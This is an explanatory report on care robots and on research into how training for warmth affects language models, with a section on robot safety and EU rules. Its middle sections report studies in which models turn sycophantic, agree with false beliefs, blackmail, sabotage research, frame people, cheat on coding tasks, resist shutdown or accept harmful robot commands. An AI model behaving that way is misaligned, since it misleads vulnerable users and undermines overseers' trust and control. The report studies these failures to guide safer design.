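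In 2018, Mossbridge, Mayet and colleagues published a fuller report, *Emotionally-Sensitive AI-driven Android Interactions Improve Social Welfare*. In the first experiment, 26 people talked with Sophia for 15 minutes. In the second, 35 people talked for 25 minutes with either Sophia, an animated version of her on a laptop, or her voice alone. Participants answered questions about their mood and feelings of love before and after the conversation, and those in the first experiment also wore a heart monitor. The p-values below give the chance of seeing a change at least as large as the one measured if there were no real change.

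| Change after the conversation | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Loving feelings | Rose (p < 0.002) | Rose (p < 0.05) |
| Unconditional love | Rose (p < 0.02) | Rose (p < 0.008) |
| Pleasant mood | Rose (p < 0.005) | No clear change |
| Arousal | No clear change | No clear change |
| Heart rate variability | Rose (p < 0.02) | Not measured |

These results suggest that people felt more loving after the sessions, but not that Sophia was the reason. No group did the same exercises with a human teacher or sat quietly for the same time, and meditation alone might raise heart rate variability. Loving feelings barely changed in the voice-only group, which Mossbridge and colleagues take as evidence that the robot and its animation had their own effect. That evidence is weak, because each group had only about a dozen people and the rise in loving feelings was not significant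 in the robot or animation group either. But the rise in unconditional love was significant with the robot.

Sophia could have this effect without understanding anyone. In the pilot, her program stalled and she said nothing for eight minutes while a man sat opposite her with his eyes closed. Her eyes were closed too, because software added the night before made her copy people's blinks. The man later described a transcendent experience, and the engineer Eddie Monroe suspected that it would have been less profound without the fault. Goertzel said that the AI can make people feel "seen" even when it does not fully understand them.

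The study did not measure Sophia's values or describe any way the participants could have changed them. She chose from a stock of prepared words, sounds and facial movements. In the second experiment, a network trained beforehand on labelled faces classified people's emotions. It had classified 63% of its validation images correctly. Another program gave Sophia goals of varying urgency and picked the action that would best satisfy the most urgent one. Many of those goals were to complete parts of the conversation.

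The project's leader, Julia Mossbridge, told readers of Big Think that her favourite rule was to have Sophia mirror every emotion except anger and disgust. This is a sensible judgement about how to treat people, and Sophia follows it because her creators wrote it as a rule.

There is less evidence about Grace. *Humanoid robot intervention vs. treatment as usual for loneliness* (Lavin, Lesage and colleagues, 2022) describes a planned trial in three Canadian care homes. Half of 74 lonely residents would have two half-hour sessions a week with Grace for eight weeks, and researchers would measure outcomes such as loneliness, stress and depression. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry entry, *Humanoid Robot vs Treatment as Usual for Loneliness*, lists the trial as withdrawn, with no participants. McGill University's *AI Digital Nurse Assistant (ADiNA)* reports that Grace did appear in a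 Montreal residence as part of a loneliness study, and that many facilities could not afford such a robot.

Even a successful trial of that design would not have tested Goertzel's argument. The design excluded people with moderate or severe dementia, so cases like the delusional phone call would have been rare, and it included no test of the robot. A direct test would save a copy of the AI before the care work and compare it with the copy that had done the work, using new cases in which pleasing someone and helping them require different actions.

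### Proposals to build concern in

Other researchers want to design AI to care about people. Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, proposed a way to do this in *Preventing antisocial robots* (Science Robotics, 2023). They warned that an AI able to work out people's feelings without sharing them could behave like a sociopath. Their solution starts with a homeostatic robot, which maintains its own internal balance. Other people's distress would disturb that balance, so hurting someone would also be bad for the robot.

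This would give the robot a motive that the swindler lacks, but not always the right one. Suppose its discomfort is half the distress it detects. A resident whose distress is 8 causes it 4 points of discomfort. If it comforts her until her distress falls to 2, it still has 1 point, but if it leaves the room and stops detecting her distress, it has none. People do something similar when they cross the road to avoid a beggar. The robot would have to keep responding to her distress when it could no longer see or hear her, which requires understanding as well as feeling. The psychologist Paul Bloom has argued that human empathy also favours people who are close or familiar, and a robot with artificial empathy could inherit the same bias.

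Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, wants developers to give AI something like maternal instincts. In August 2025 he told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that people would not be able to keep much smarter machines submissive. The only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He said he did not know how to build such instincts technically.

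A baby's crying works because its mother already cares, and evolution had a long time to produce that care. Hinton's example shows that such an arrangement can exist, but not how to produce it. Mothers also put their own children first, and people would need an AI to care about strangers too. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, rejected his framing at the same conference and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. He compared instincts to objectives and guardrails that engineers build into a system, and named empathy and submission to humans as two of them. His proposal partly answers the question of how to build such an AI, but it includes submission, which Hinton expects to fail, and engineers would still have to specify empathy.

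Rousse's paper states Li's worry more fully, drawing on the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the writer Brian Christian. Gopnik thinks a good caregiver helps people become able to act for themselves. Christian expects that AI may one day be stronger than people and look after them, and fears it could spoil them. Babies grow up and need their mothers less, but an AI that kept mothering adults could leave them passive. Rousse thinks they might lose their own capacity to care about things.

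Christian also notes that carers often act against someone's immediate wishes for that person's wider good. The nurse who asked the robot to correct the patient may have been doing this, or she may have wanted a quieter ward. An AI that cared about the patient would sometimes have to act against her wishes, and it could be wrong about what was good for her.

Rousse does not think care is enough, because caring in his sense is morally neutral. Drug cartels, for example, care about their operations. He therefore adds requirements such as accountability, respect for people's autonomy and a ban on domination. The subtitle of Zarathustra Goertzel's five-page conference paper *Beneficial AGI* (2024) is more optimistic: "Care and Collaboration Are All You Need". Collaboration might meet some of Rousse's requirements, but it can also serve harmful ends, as it does in a cartel.

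*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) reverses Hinton's picture and proposes that people act as the parents. It recommends "autonomy-supporting parenting" for the most advanced AI systems, so that they come to hold values as their own instead of obeying imposed ones. The paper predicts that such systems would be more stable, less inclined to deceive people or exploit flaws in their reward, and better at making decisions in cases that neither the training data nor written rules cover. The paper acknowledges that these predictions still need testing, but they concern the AI's behaviour, which Loving AI did not measure. A care robot that has to obey the nurse, please the patient and satisfy its owner would get little of this support for autonomy.

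## Does training for warmth or care change how a model behaves elsewhere?

A care robot that runs on a language model has that model's habits as well as its fluency. Some of the robots in Chan and colleagues' review used GPT-4o, and University of Oxford researchers have trained a version of GPT-4o to be warmer and counted its mistakes. Such experiments need only the model, so researchers can ask it thousands of questions and compare copies that differ in a single respect. The experiments don't test any effects of a robot's sensors, body and surroundings.

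### How a narrow change spreads

A language model turns text into numbers and multiplies them by large tables of numbers called weights. Its developers first set the weights by training the model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand kind replies, and adjusts the weights to make similar replies more likely.

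One cheap method, low-rank adaptation, keeps an original table W as it is and learns a correction to it:

new weights = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

B and A are two narrow tables, r is their width, and α sets the strength of the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r at 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The model uses this correction for every word it reads or writes, whether the subject is a bereavement or a tax form, so the method doesn't limit the kindness to the conversations the trainers had in mind.

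Which behaviours carry over to other settings depends on what the model learned from its training examples. On one account, called persona selection, a model has learned from human writing to produce many kinds of character, and fine-tuning gives it evidence about which one to play. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) contrasts "I am risk-averse", which describes a character, with "Whenever X, I do Y", which is a rule for one situation. Its results favour training texts that describe who the model is. A model trained on a night nurse's replies might learn a rule about speaking quietly after ten, the character of a kind person, or the character of someone who avoids upsetting anybody. Either character could affect how the model behaved if it later worked for a bank, but the rule would not.

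### Warmer models make more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) on warmer versions of ChatGPT's replies to real people. GPT-4o rewrote all 3,667 replies from 1,617 conversations. Its instructions, given in their preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, validate feelings and say "we", while keeping every fact.

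The researchers then tested the original and warm versions of each model on the same questions, with 500 each from tests of trivia, common misconceptions and medical knowledge, and 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the test. The warm models' error rates were higher by an average of 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. These averages are well below the increase of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. When someone asked whether vegetarian food from shops commonly contains hidden meat, the warm Llama-70b replied that it was "so glad" they had reached out and that many products can contain hidden meat.

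In other versions of the test, the user added a personal remark, a false belief or both. For example, a user might say they feel down about everything, ask whether the Earth is flat, and add that they think it is.

| What the user's message contained | Additional errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and some emotion | 8.9 points |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 points |
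| The question and admiration or deference | 5.2 points |
| The question and a false belief | 11 points |
| The question, some emotion and a false belief | 12.1 points |

The figures come from several statistical analyses, so small differences between the rows mean little. Sadness stands out because anger and happiness did not clearly change the effect. If the figure for sadness held in a care home where sad residents asked a robot 50 factual questions a day, they would get about six more wrong answers a day.

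Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on one of the tests. The warm models' replies were shorter, but after the researchers allowed for length, warmth still added 7.0 points to the error rate.

In the most useful control, three models trained on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't explain the warm models' mistakes, although warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

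The researchers also prompted three unmodified models to be warm. Errors tended to rise again, but by smaller and less consistent amounts. A robot builder who writes "you are a caring companion" into the prompt may therefore see some increase in errors even without fine-tuning the model.

Nobody yet knows why warmth has this drawback. People often soften the truth to spare each other's feelings, so models may have learned from human writing that kindness and agreement go together. Human raters may also have rewarded pleasant answers over correct ones during earlier training. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on warm replies that still express disagreement, such as those of skilled therapists.

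Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training also makes models easier to prompt into producing harmful material, which the Oxford tests did not find. They suspected that the training examples contributed to this as well as the warmth, so they built training conversations in which the user is disagreeable and the model stays warm while calming things down. This is sensible to try, because training only on warmth towards pleasant users gives a model no examples of refusing someone kindly.

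The Oxford tests are only a partial guide to dementia care. A reply fails if it agrees that the Earth is flat, but the patient who thought someone had stolen her purse may have needed neither agreement nor correction, so a model could score perfectly on trivia and still respond badly to her. The tests are more useful for questions where a wrong answer is dangerous, such as whether an upset resident is right that she hasn't had her tablets yet.

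### When approval becomes the reward

The Oxford models became more sycophantic although nobody rewarded them for pleasing users. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, trained an update to GPT-4o with such a reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

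OpenAI thinks that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, may have tipped the model over together by weakening the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that training scores each reply as follows:

reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

If a reply's score is (1 − w) × quality + w × approval, then w is the weight given to approval. An honest reply has a quality of 8 and an approval of 4, while a flattering reply has a quality of 3 and an approval of 9. If one change raises w from 0 to 0.3, the honest reply still scores higher, 6.8 to 4.8. A second change of the same size would look just as harmless by itself, but together they raise w to 0.6, and the flattering reply scores higher, 6.6 to 5.6.

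OpenAI's checks missed the problem. None of its pre-release tests covered sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

A care-home manager could make the same mistake with a robot that residents rate highly, and a robot that learns from how long people talk to it uses an even cruder measure of success. OpenAI also saw cases in which the model's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so in general. Care robots are designed to keep such memories in their user models.

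### Bad conduct spreads, and good conduct can too

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues give illegal recommendations and disturbing views as examples of this effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that the damage is broad but uneven. They could predict which test questions would later draw worse answers from a model's internal activity before the narrow training. The same bad examples may therefore do different harm in different models.

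If a few bad examples can make a model behave worse in general, a few good ones might make it behave better. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with conversations about health, the setting closest to care work, and rewarded beneficial behaviour in them. The project's examples of such behaviour include correcting an unsupported medical claim and planning a safe withdrawal from a medicine. A comparison model had the same amount of training, all on the usual data.

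The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by 11.3 points on average. Fourteen of the gains and one decline were statistically significant. On programming tasks that the models could not solve honestly, the score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. The score for avoiding deception in written reasoning rose from 59.5% to 66.3%. The paper's abstract also lists general misalignment among the improvements, but that score rose only from 84.0% to 87.7%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

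A second model was trained on beneficial conversations in 12 fields, including law and education. It beat the comparison model on 44 of 53 tests and did significantly worse on three. On a test of how well models handle unhealthy emotional reliance, it scored 100% and the comparison model scored 82.5%.

OpenAI ran these tests on its own models. The health-trained model differed from the other in both the subject of its conversations and the behaviour that earned a reward, and Jagadeesh and colleagues did not report a third model that talked about health under the usual rewards. Their result therefore supports training models on good conduct, for which health is one possible setting, but it doesn't show that caring for the sick has a special effect.

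Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has found that explanations help a model's good conduct carry over to other situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave copies of one model different further training. They then measured how often each copy would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime in fictional scenarios where doing so could help it reach a goal.

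| Further training | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics and values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as many of those | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | About 1% |

Training on advice worked with one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of temptation examples. The advice examples were also much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice, while in the test Claude could act. Helping someone through a hard decision is closer to care work than resisting the temptation to blackmail someone, so the result is encouraging for the idea that training for care could teach a model something general.

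But the quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, only slightly better than with no further training. Real care records contain many hurried and badly judged replies, and a model that copied them might learn very little.

Stated principles can also determine what a model learns from its examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about their principles, then fine-tuned both identically, and the models ended up with different values. In the stolen purse case, explaining why the nurse wanted a firm answer might determine which of several lessons a model learns. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also reports, from experiments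 with small models, that behaviour transfers better when training includes the reason for it. One of the behaviours used was resistance to being shut down, so including reasons may help bad behaviour transfer too.

It is less clear how long the benefits last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits they saw survived further training, and Jagadeesh and colleagues found that their model held up better than the comparison model when they deliberately trained it to give bad medical advice. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) cites less encouraging work, in which later training in other skills, or a small share of conflicting examples, erased some effects. Good test results also haven't ended misconduct. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies in which leading models from several companies sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

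### Turning up "loving"

Researchers can also change a model's warmth directly, without training it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" or "desperate". They recorded the model's internal activity on each story and calculated a pattern, or vector, for each emotion:

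emotion vector = average activity for that emotion − average activity for all the emotions

They also removed patterns that appeared in unemotional text. Adding a vector to the model's activity while it writes is called steering, and subtracting the vector steers the model in the opposite direction.

Steering towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it harsher. In one test, a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters and said they were now afraid to paint. The model called this a gift and suggested painting scenes of hope when steered towards "loving", but rejected the idea more bluntly than usual when steered away from it.

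The Oxford team found the same trade-off using a different method and an older model. But the unsteered model did rather well here. It told the painter that coincidence was the most likely explanation, suggested a way to test the claim, and took the fear seriously. So a model can be kind and honest in the same reply, at least when nobody pushes its warmth too far.

Other emotions had larger effects. In one scenario, an early version of the model blackmailed someone in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering towards "calm" reduced it to zero. Steering towards "desperate" also made the model cheat more on impossible programming tasks, sometimes with no sign of agitation in what it wrote. A robot's soothing tone would therefore be poor evidence of what is driving its behaviour.

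None of this shows that the model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues found that it uses the same vectors for its own replies, the user and characters in stories. The vectors mostly follow whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the team found no lasting mood, though their method could have missed one. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that human writing contains the relations between fear, anger and joy, so a model could learn those relations and use them to predict text without having emotions. Better evidence would be an internal state that tracks what has happened to the system itself.

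The "loving" vector is also evidence against the model bonding with anyone in particular. It was active in all 12 emotional situations the researchers tried, from a child's first steps to a burglary, although the model had no history with any of the users. Something similar in a care robot might make it gentle with Ann, but it would be just as gentle with the next person in her room.

### What carries over to a robot

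The warmth, health and emotion experiments all used text. The finding most likely to carry over to robots is that a warmer model agrees more readily with false beliefs, because a robot's speech comes from the same kind of model. A nursing robot would often work in the conditions that produced the most errors, with people who are both sad and mistaken. A hotel robot might agree with a guest who wrongly thinks the pool is open until midnight. The hotel can reduce that risk by making the robot look up the opening hours, but a nursing robot can't check most of what a lonely resident says in a database.

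The size of the effect is much less certain. The Oxford team used models from 2024 and simple fine-tuning, and companies with better methods may have reduced the side effects of training for warmth. A robot also hears speech, remembers people and talks with them for months, while most of the Oxford team's questions were not part of a longer conversation.

Robots act as well as talk, and their actions may matter more. According to Kutasov and colleagues, most of Claude 4's training in good conduct consisted of ordinary chat, which was not enough once the model had tools. Training on advice later improved its behaviour with tools, but those tools were for sending emails and changing files. These experiments cannot show whether training in gentle conversation would make a robot more careful with a frail person's arm.

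### A trial with care records

Researchers could test whether care work has a general effect by making four versions of one model. They would train two on records of care, such as conversations about pain, meals and bad nights, and two on neutral service records, such as room bookings, deliveries and lost luggage. They would match the two kinds of records for length and politeness, and remove anything resembling the later tests.

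In each pair, one version would earn its reward from the approval of the person in the record, and the other from independent experts' judgement of what was good for that person. This fills the gap in the OpenAI experiment by separating the subject of the work from the behaviour that the training rewards.

The tests would use tasks unrelated to care or hotels. In one, the model plans lorry routes and can meet a deadline by cancelling a driver's rest. In another, it checks software for a client who wants to ignore a flaw that exposes strangers' addresses. Some tests should set the user's wishes against the interests of people who never appear in the conversation, to detect a model that cares only about its user. Graders would mark the answers without knowing which version of the model wrote them. The researchers should also repeat the Oxford questions to check whether any version became both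 kinder and less truthful.

If both care versions made fewer harmful choices than both service versions, the care itself would seem to matter. If the versions that learned from experts did better whichever records they used, then records of carrying luggage could teach a model as much as records of nursing, as long as the right behavior was rewarded. Care records might also help when experts set the rewards but do harm when the model is rewarded for winning approval, since a distressed patient gives it more chances to learn to please.

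Chance differences between training runs could mislead the researchers. Suppose repeating the same training with the examples in a different random order typically shifts the rate of harmful choices by 3 percentage points. The difference between two single runs then has a typical error of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, so a gap of 5 points would be weak evidence that the two versions differ. Averaging ten runs of each version would reduce the error to 3 × √(2 ÷ 10), or about 1.3 points.

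The researchers could then install the versions in identical robots and test them in a mock flat with actors. An actor might ask for a second dose of medicine, or fall while the robot was busy with someone else's request. Repeating all the tests after a routine software update would show whether the model had kept anything it learned from care.

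## What are the dangers of care robots, and which rules apply?

A robot that falls on a frail resident could break their hip, while the same accident might only bruise an actor in a mock flat. Care robots can also harm people without touching them, through a wrong answer about medicine, a leaked recording or pressure on someone who depends on them.

### Falls, collisions and lifting

A robot's risk of falling depends on how it stays upright. A wheeled robot with a broad base stays standing when someone cuts its power. A robot on two legs has to keep adjusting its balance, so a power cut or a control error can make it fall, as Carole Franklin of the American trade body A3 explained in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). An emergency stop button is therefore much less useful on a humanoid, because pressing it could make the robot fall onto the person beside it.

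A rough calculation gives an idea of the impact. Treat the robot as a uniform rod of length L that tips over about its feet. If all the energy of the fall goes into rotation, the top of the rod reaches the floor at a speed of:

v = √(3gL)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, v is about 7.1 metres per second, or 25 kilometres an hour. If it weighs 60 kilograms, the fall releases about 500 joules. A real humanoid may bend its knees or put out an arm, and it would hit a seated person before reaching full speed. But the fall can take little more than a second, and a person using a walking frame can't step back that fast.

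A wheeled robot can knock someone over by nudging their walking frame, or trip them if it stops in a dim corridor. Some machines detect obstacles only at a fixed height and could miss a resident lying on the floor. Makers can limit a robot's speed and weight, pad its edges and add lower sensors. These measures don't stop a robot from spilling hot drinks, and the humanoid D1 repeatedly spilled liquid at its Tokyo trial.

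Lifting is harder to make safe, because stopping halfway leaves a person in the air. A lifting robot has to hold the person when the power fails and let staff lower them by hand.

The main safety standard for these machines is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), which covers three types: mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people. It describes the hazards of each type and sets requirements for reducing them to an acceptable level, including hazards from contact between robot and person. The standard excludes toys and medical devices, so whether it applies can depend on what the maker says the robot is for. PARO, for example, is a medical device in the United States. If a robot is excluded, a care home should ask which standard the maker applied instead.

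ISO has registered the final draft of a new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, for formal approval. It covers commercial as well as personal use, which should suit hotel robots better. It also has more on functional safety, meaning whether protective functions such as braking work when needed. It still excludes medical uses.

ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that fall over when they lose power. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, and Franklin told ZDNet Korea that they aim to publish in about May 2028. The standard is for industrial robots. A care home that buys a humanoid before it is published should at least ask the maker to demonstrate what happens when the power fails.

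Standards are voluntary, though customers and regulators often insist on them. In the European Union, the binding rules are in the Machinery Directive. The Machinery Regulation, which also covers autonomous systems and cybersecurity, will replace it on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have applied its requirements for high-risk AI directly to machinery. This summer, lawmakers changed that with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission must now write those requirements into the machinery rules, and they must apply from 2 August 2028.

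Even then, few care robots may be affected. *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), from Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, sets out two conditions for AI in a machine to count as high-risk. The AI must be meant to protect people or property, or be able to endanger them if it fails. The machine must also belong to a class that requires an outside assessment, although some makers can avoid the assessment by following agreed standards. The department expects relatively few machines to meet both conditions at present, so many makers of care robots will probably keep certifying their own products.

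The maker's stated purpose decides whether software has a safety function. Software that detects a person in the robot's path clearly has one, while software that only assists or entertains the user does not. This distinction suits care robots poorly, because a wrong statement about medication can do more harm than a bump. Medicine reminder software might still meet the condition about failure, since a missed reminder can endanger the user.

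Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change because AI increasingly replaces mechanical guards, and its failure can injure or kill workers. Carers who work near robots all day have reason to share this concern. EUROGIP thinks lawmakers aim to reorganise the duties without abolishing them, and expects the effect to depend on what the Commission writes. Until then, the general safety requirements for machines apply.

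### Wrong advice and dangerous orders

A language model can produce false medical claims that sound as fluent as true ones. If a resident asks a robot whether she may take another painkiller, she has no easy way to check the answer, and a confident but wrong "yes" could put her in hospital.

The simplest safeguard is an instruction in the prompt not to give medical advice. It is easy to add, but the model may not always follow it. Qiu and colleagues also describe a robot for people with osteoarthritis that bases its answers on a list of approved hospital sources. This makes the model less likely to invent information, but it can still summarise the sources badly, and they don't show which medicines a particular resident has taken that day.

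Another approach is to have a person check the output. One voice assistant collects symptoms from older people and summarises them for a clinician, without giving advice. But if the speech recogniser turned "no chest pain" into "chest pain", the summary would repeat the error. The clinician may also not read the summary for hours, so emergencies need a different route. Some designers split the work between several models, for instance one for free conversation and another for memory testing, which makes each part easier to check. Others use stock replies when the software's confidence is low.

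Few studies report their failures in any detail, so nobody can say how well these measures work together. Qiu and colleagues want researchers to always report the types of failure, how often a person intervened, and the version of the model. The version matters because a company can change the model after a trial ends.

A small trial without accidents is weak evidence of safety. If a robot handles n independent conversations and none goes dangerously wrong, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of dangerous conversations is roughly 3 ÷ n. After 300 safe conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. In a home where 20 residents each speak to the robot ten times a day, that rate would mean 730 dangerous conversations out of 73,000 a year. To be 95% confident of fewer than one a year, researchers would need about 219,000 conversations without a dangerous failure.

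The risks are greater when a language model also chooses the robot's actions. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Andrew Hundt, Rumaisa Azeem and colleagues asked several language models how a robot should treat different people and whether it should carry out certain instructions. Some answers were openly discriminatory. For instance, models labelled people described as "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "able-bodied". Every model also failed safety tests that presented harmful tasks in everyday language. Models accepted instructions to take away someone's mobility aid, intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife and photograph people in the shower without consent.

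The models answered in writing, and no robot acted on their answers. They are also several generations old, and newer ones probably refuse the crudest requests, but requests in a care home are seldom so crude. A physiotherapist may have a good reason to say "take her walking frame away for a minute", and an impatient visitor may use the same words. A model that refuses both is useless to the physiotherapist, but accepting both could leave a woman stranded in her chair.

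To avoid relying on the model's judgement alone, engineers can give the robot a short list of permitted actions, limit its force and speed in separate software that the model can't change, and require a staff member to confirm any action that affects medicine, mobility aids or doors. Qiu and colleagues similarly expect near-term robots to work within a fixed set of skills and hand over to a person when the robots' confidence is too low. But a robot limited to a short list of actions will fail at many harmless requests.

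In the EU, software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment falls under medical device law, which requires clinical evidence. A companion robot sold for "wellbeing" is usually not covered, even if its users ask it about their medication every day. People it harms will have a stronger claim under the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. It compensates people after they are harmed, and a resident would still need someone to notice that the robot's advice had made her ill.

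### Cameras, confidences and hackers

A bedside camera used to detect falls also records residents being washed, roommates undressing and carers losing their temper. A robot's record of conversations can reveal even more, because residents may tell it about their debts, old affairs and which of their children they trust. Sharkey and Sharkey ask whether parents would want their children to know everything they had said about them in a conversation they thought was private.

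Sharkey and Sharkey suggest that a robot could do the equivalent of knocking before it enters a room and show a large flashing light whenever it is recording. A person with advanced dementia may not understand the light, so carers have to protect her privacy. Unless she agreed to the recordings while she was able to, Sharkey and Sharkey want them destroyed by default after any immediate medical use. They also argue that only the person's own greater wellbeing can justify the intrusion, which rules out watching residents to save on staff.

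A maker can reduce the exposure further by not collecting the pictures. A depth sensor can detect that someone is on the floor without showing her face, and a robot can process video on board and send staff only an alert. These measures make it harder to investigate an accident. One compromise is to log what the robot did and when, but delete what the resident said.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data extra protection and limits collection to what the stated purpose requires. It doesn't ban bedside cameras, but a care home needs a legal basis for each use, and a resident's consent isn't a valid basis if she can't understand what she is agreeing to.

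Most robots that run on language models send speech to a company's servers. In *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, Respess, Blalock, Lobaton and their colleagues argue that a care robot should run its model locally and offline, with several layers of encryption and authentication. They reached this view while working with Sava, a Pepper robot that they tried with 11 older adults and nine family carers. A local model keeps what people tell the robot in the building, but it will usually be smaller than the best online models, and someone has to visit to install updates.

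Hackers are a further danger because they could control a robot's movements. In 2022 the security company Cynerio disclosed five flaws in TUG, a robot made by Aethon that carries medicines and supplies around hospitals. An attacker could have used the flaws to drive the robots, look through their cameras and interfere with deliveries. Aethon released fixes. The same kind of flaw would be serious in a hotel, where delivery robots call lifts and reach the guests' corridors at night.

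The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products to deal with security flaws for as long as people are likely to use the product, normally at least five years. Its main duties apply from December 2027. The act excludes medical devices, which have their own security rules. Buyers can already ask how long the maker will supply security updates, and they can keep the robot off the network that holds residents' records.

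### Influence over people who depend on the robot

A resident who relies on a robot for company may follow its suggestions to please it. If the robot's maker profits from her attention or her subscription, those suggestions may not be for her benefit.

Article 5 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, bans AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies when this materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, even if the maker did not intend the distortion.

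Suppose a doll tells a widow with dementia that it will die unless she renews her subscription. She is vulnerable, and the plea changes what she does. A court might not consider the loss of €15 a month significant harm, but it very likely would if she spent her savings on the doll or stopped seeing her daughter. The robot that learned to keep a resident chatting instead of sending her to lunch is a harder case, because one missed lunch is a small harm. A regulator would have to add up months of isolation and show that the robot had caused them.

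Article 5 also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In a care home, one camera may film both a resident and her carer. The home may not use it to judge whether the carer is irritable, but Article 5 does not stop it from inferring the resident's mood. The ban likewise covers a hotel's receptionist but not its guests. Residents may benefit if software detects their distress, which is a reason to treat them differently, but they are also the least able to object or leave.

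Outside the banned settings, the AI Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk. Makers will have to manage its risks, document how it works and allow for human oversight. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties (Future of Life Institute, *AI Act Documents*, 2026), and those for emotion recognition now apply from 2 December 2027. People already have a right to know when such a system is used on them.

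The AI Act's definition of emotion recognition covers emotions only when they are inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it excludes a robot that concludes from a transcript that someone is lonely. It also excludes pain detectors, because pain counts as a physical state, not an emotion.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text, shows that only a short list of the AI Act's articles applies to high-risk AI in machinery, and that Article 5, which contains the Act's bans, is not on it. Read literally, the text would exempt a robot's most safety-critical AI from those bans. This should matter little if conversation and collision avoidance are separate systems, but a maker that used one model for both could try to argue that the bans don't apply.

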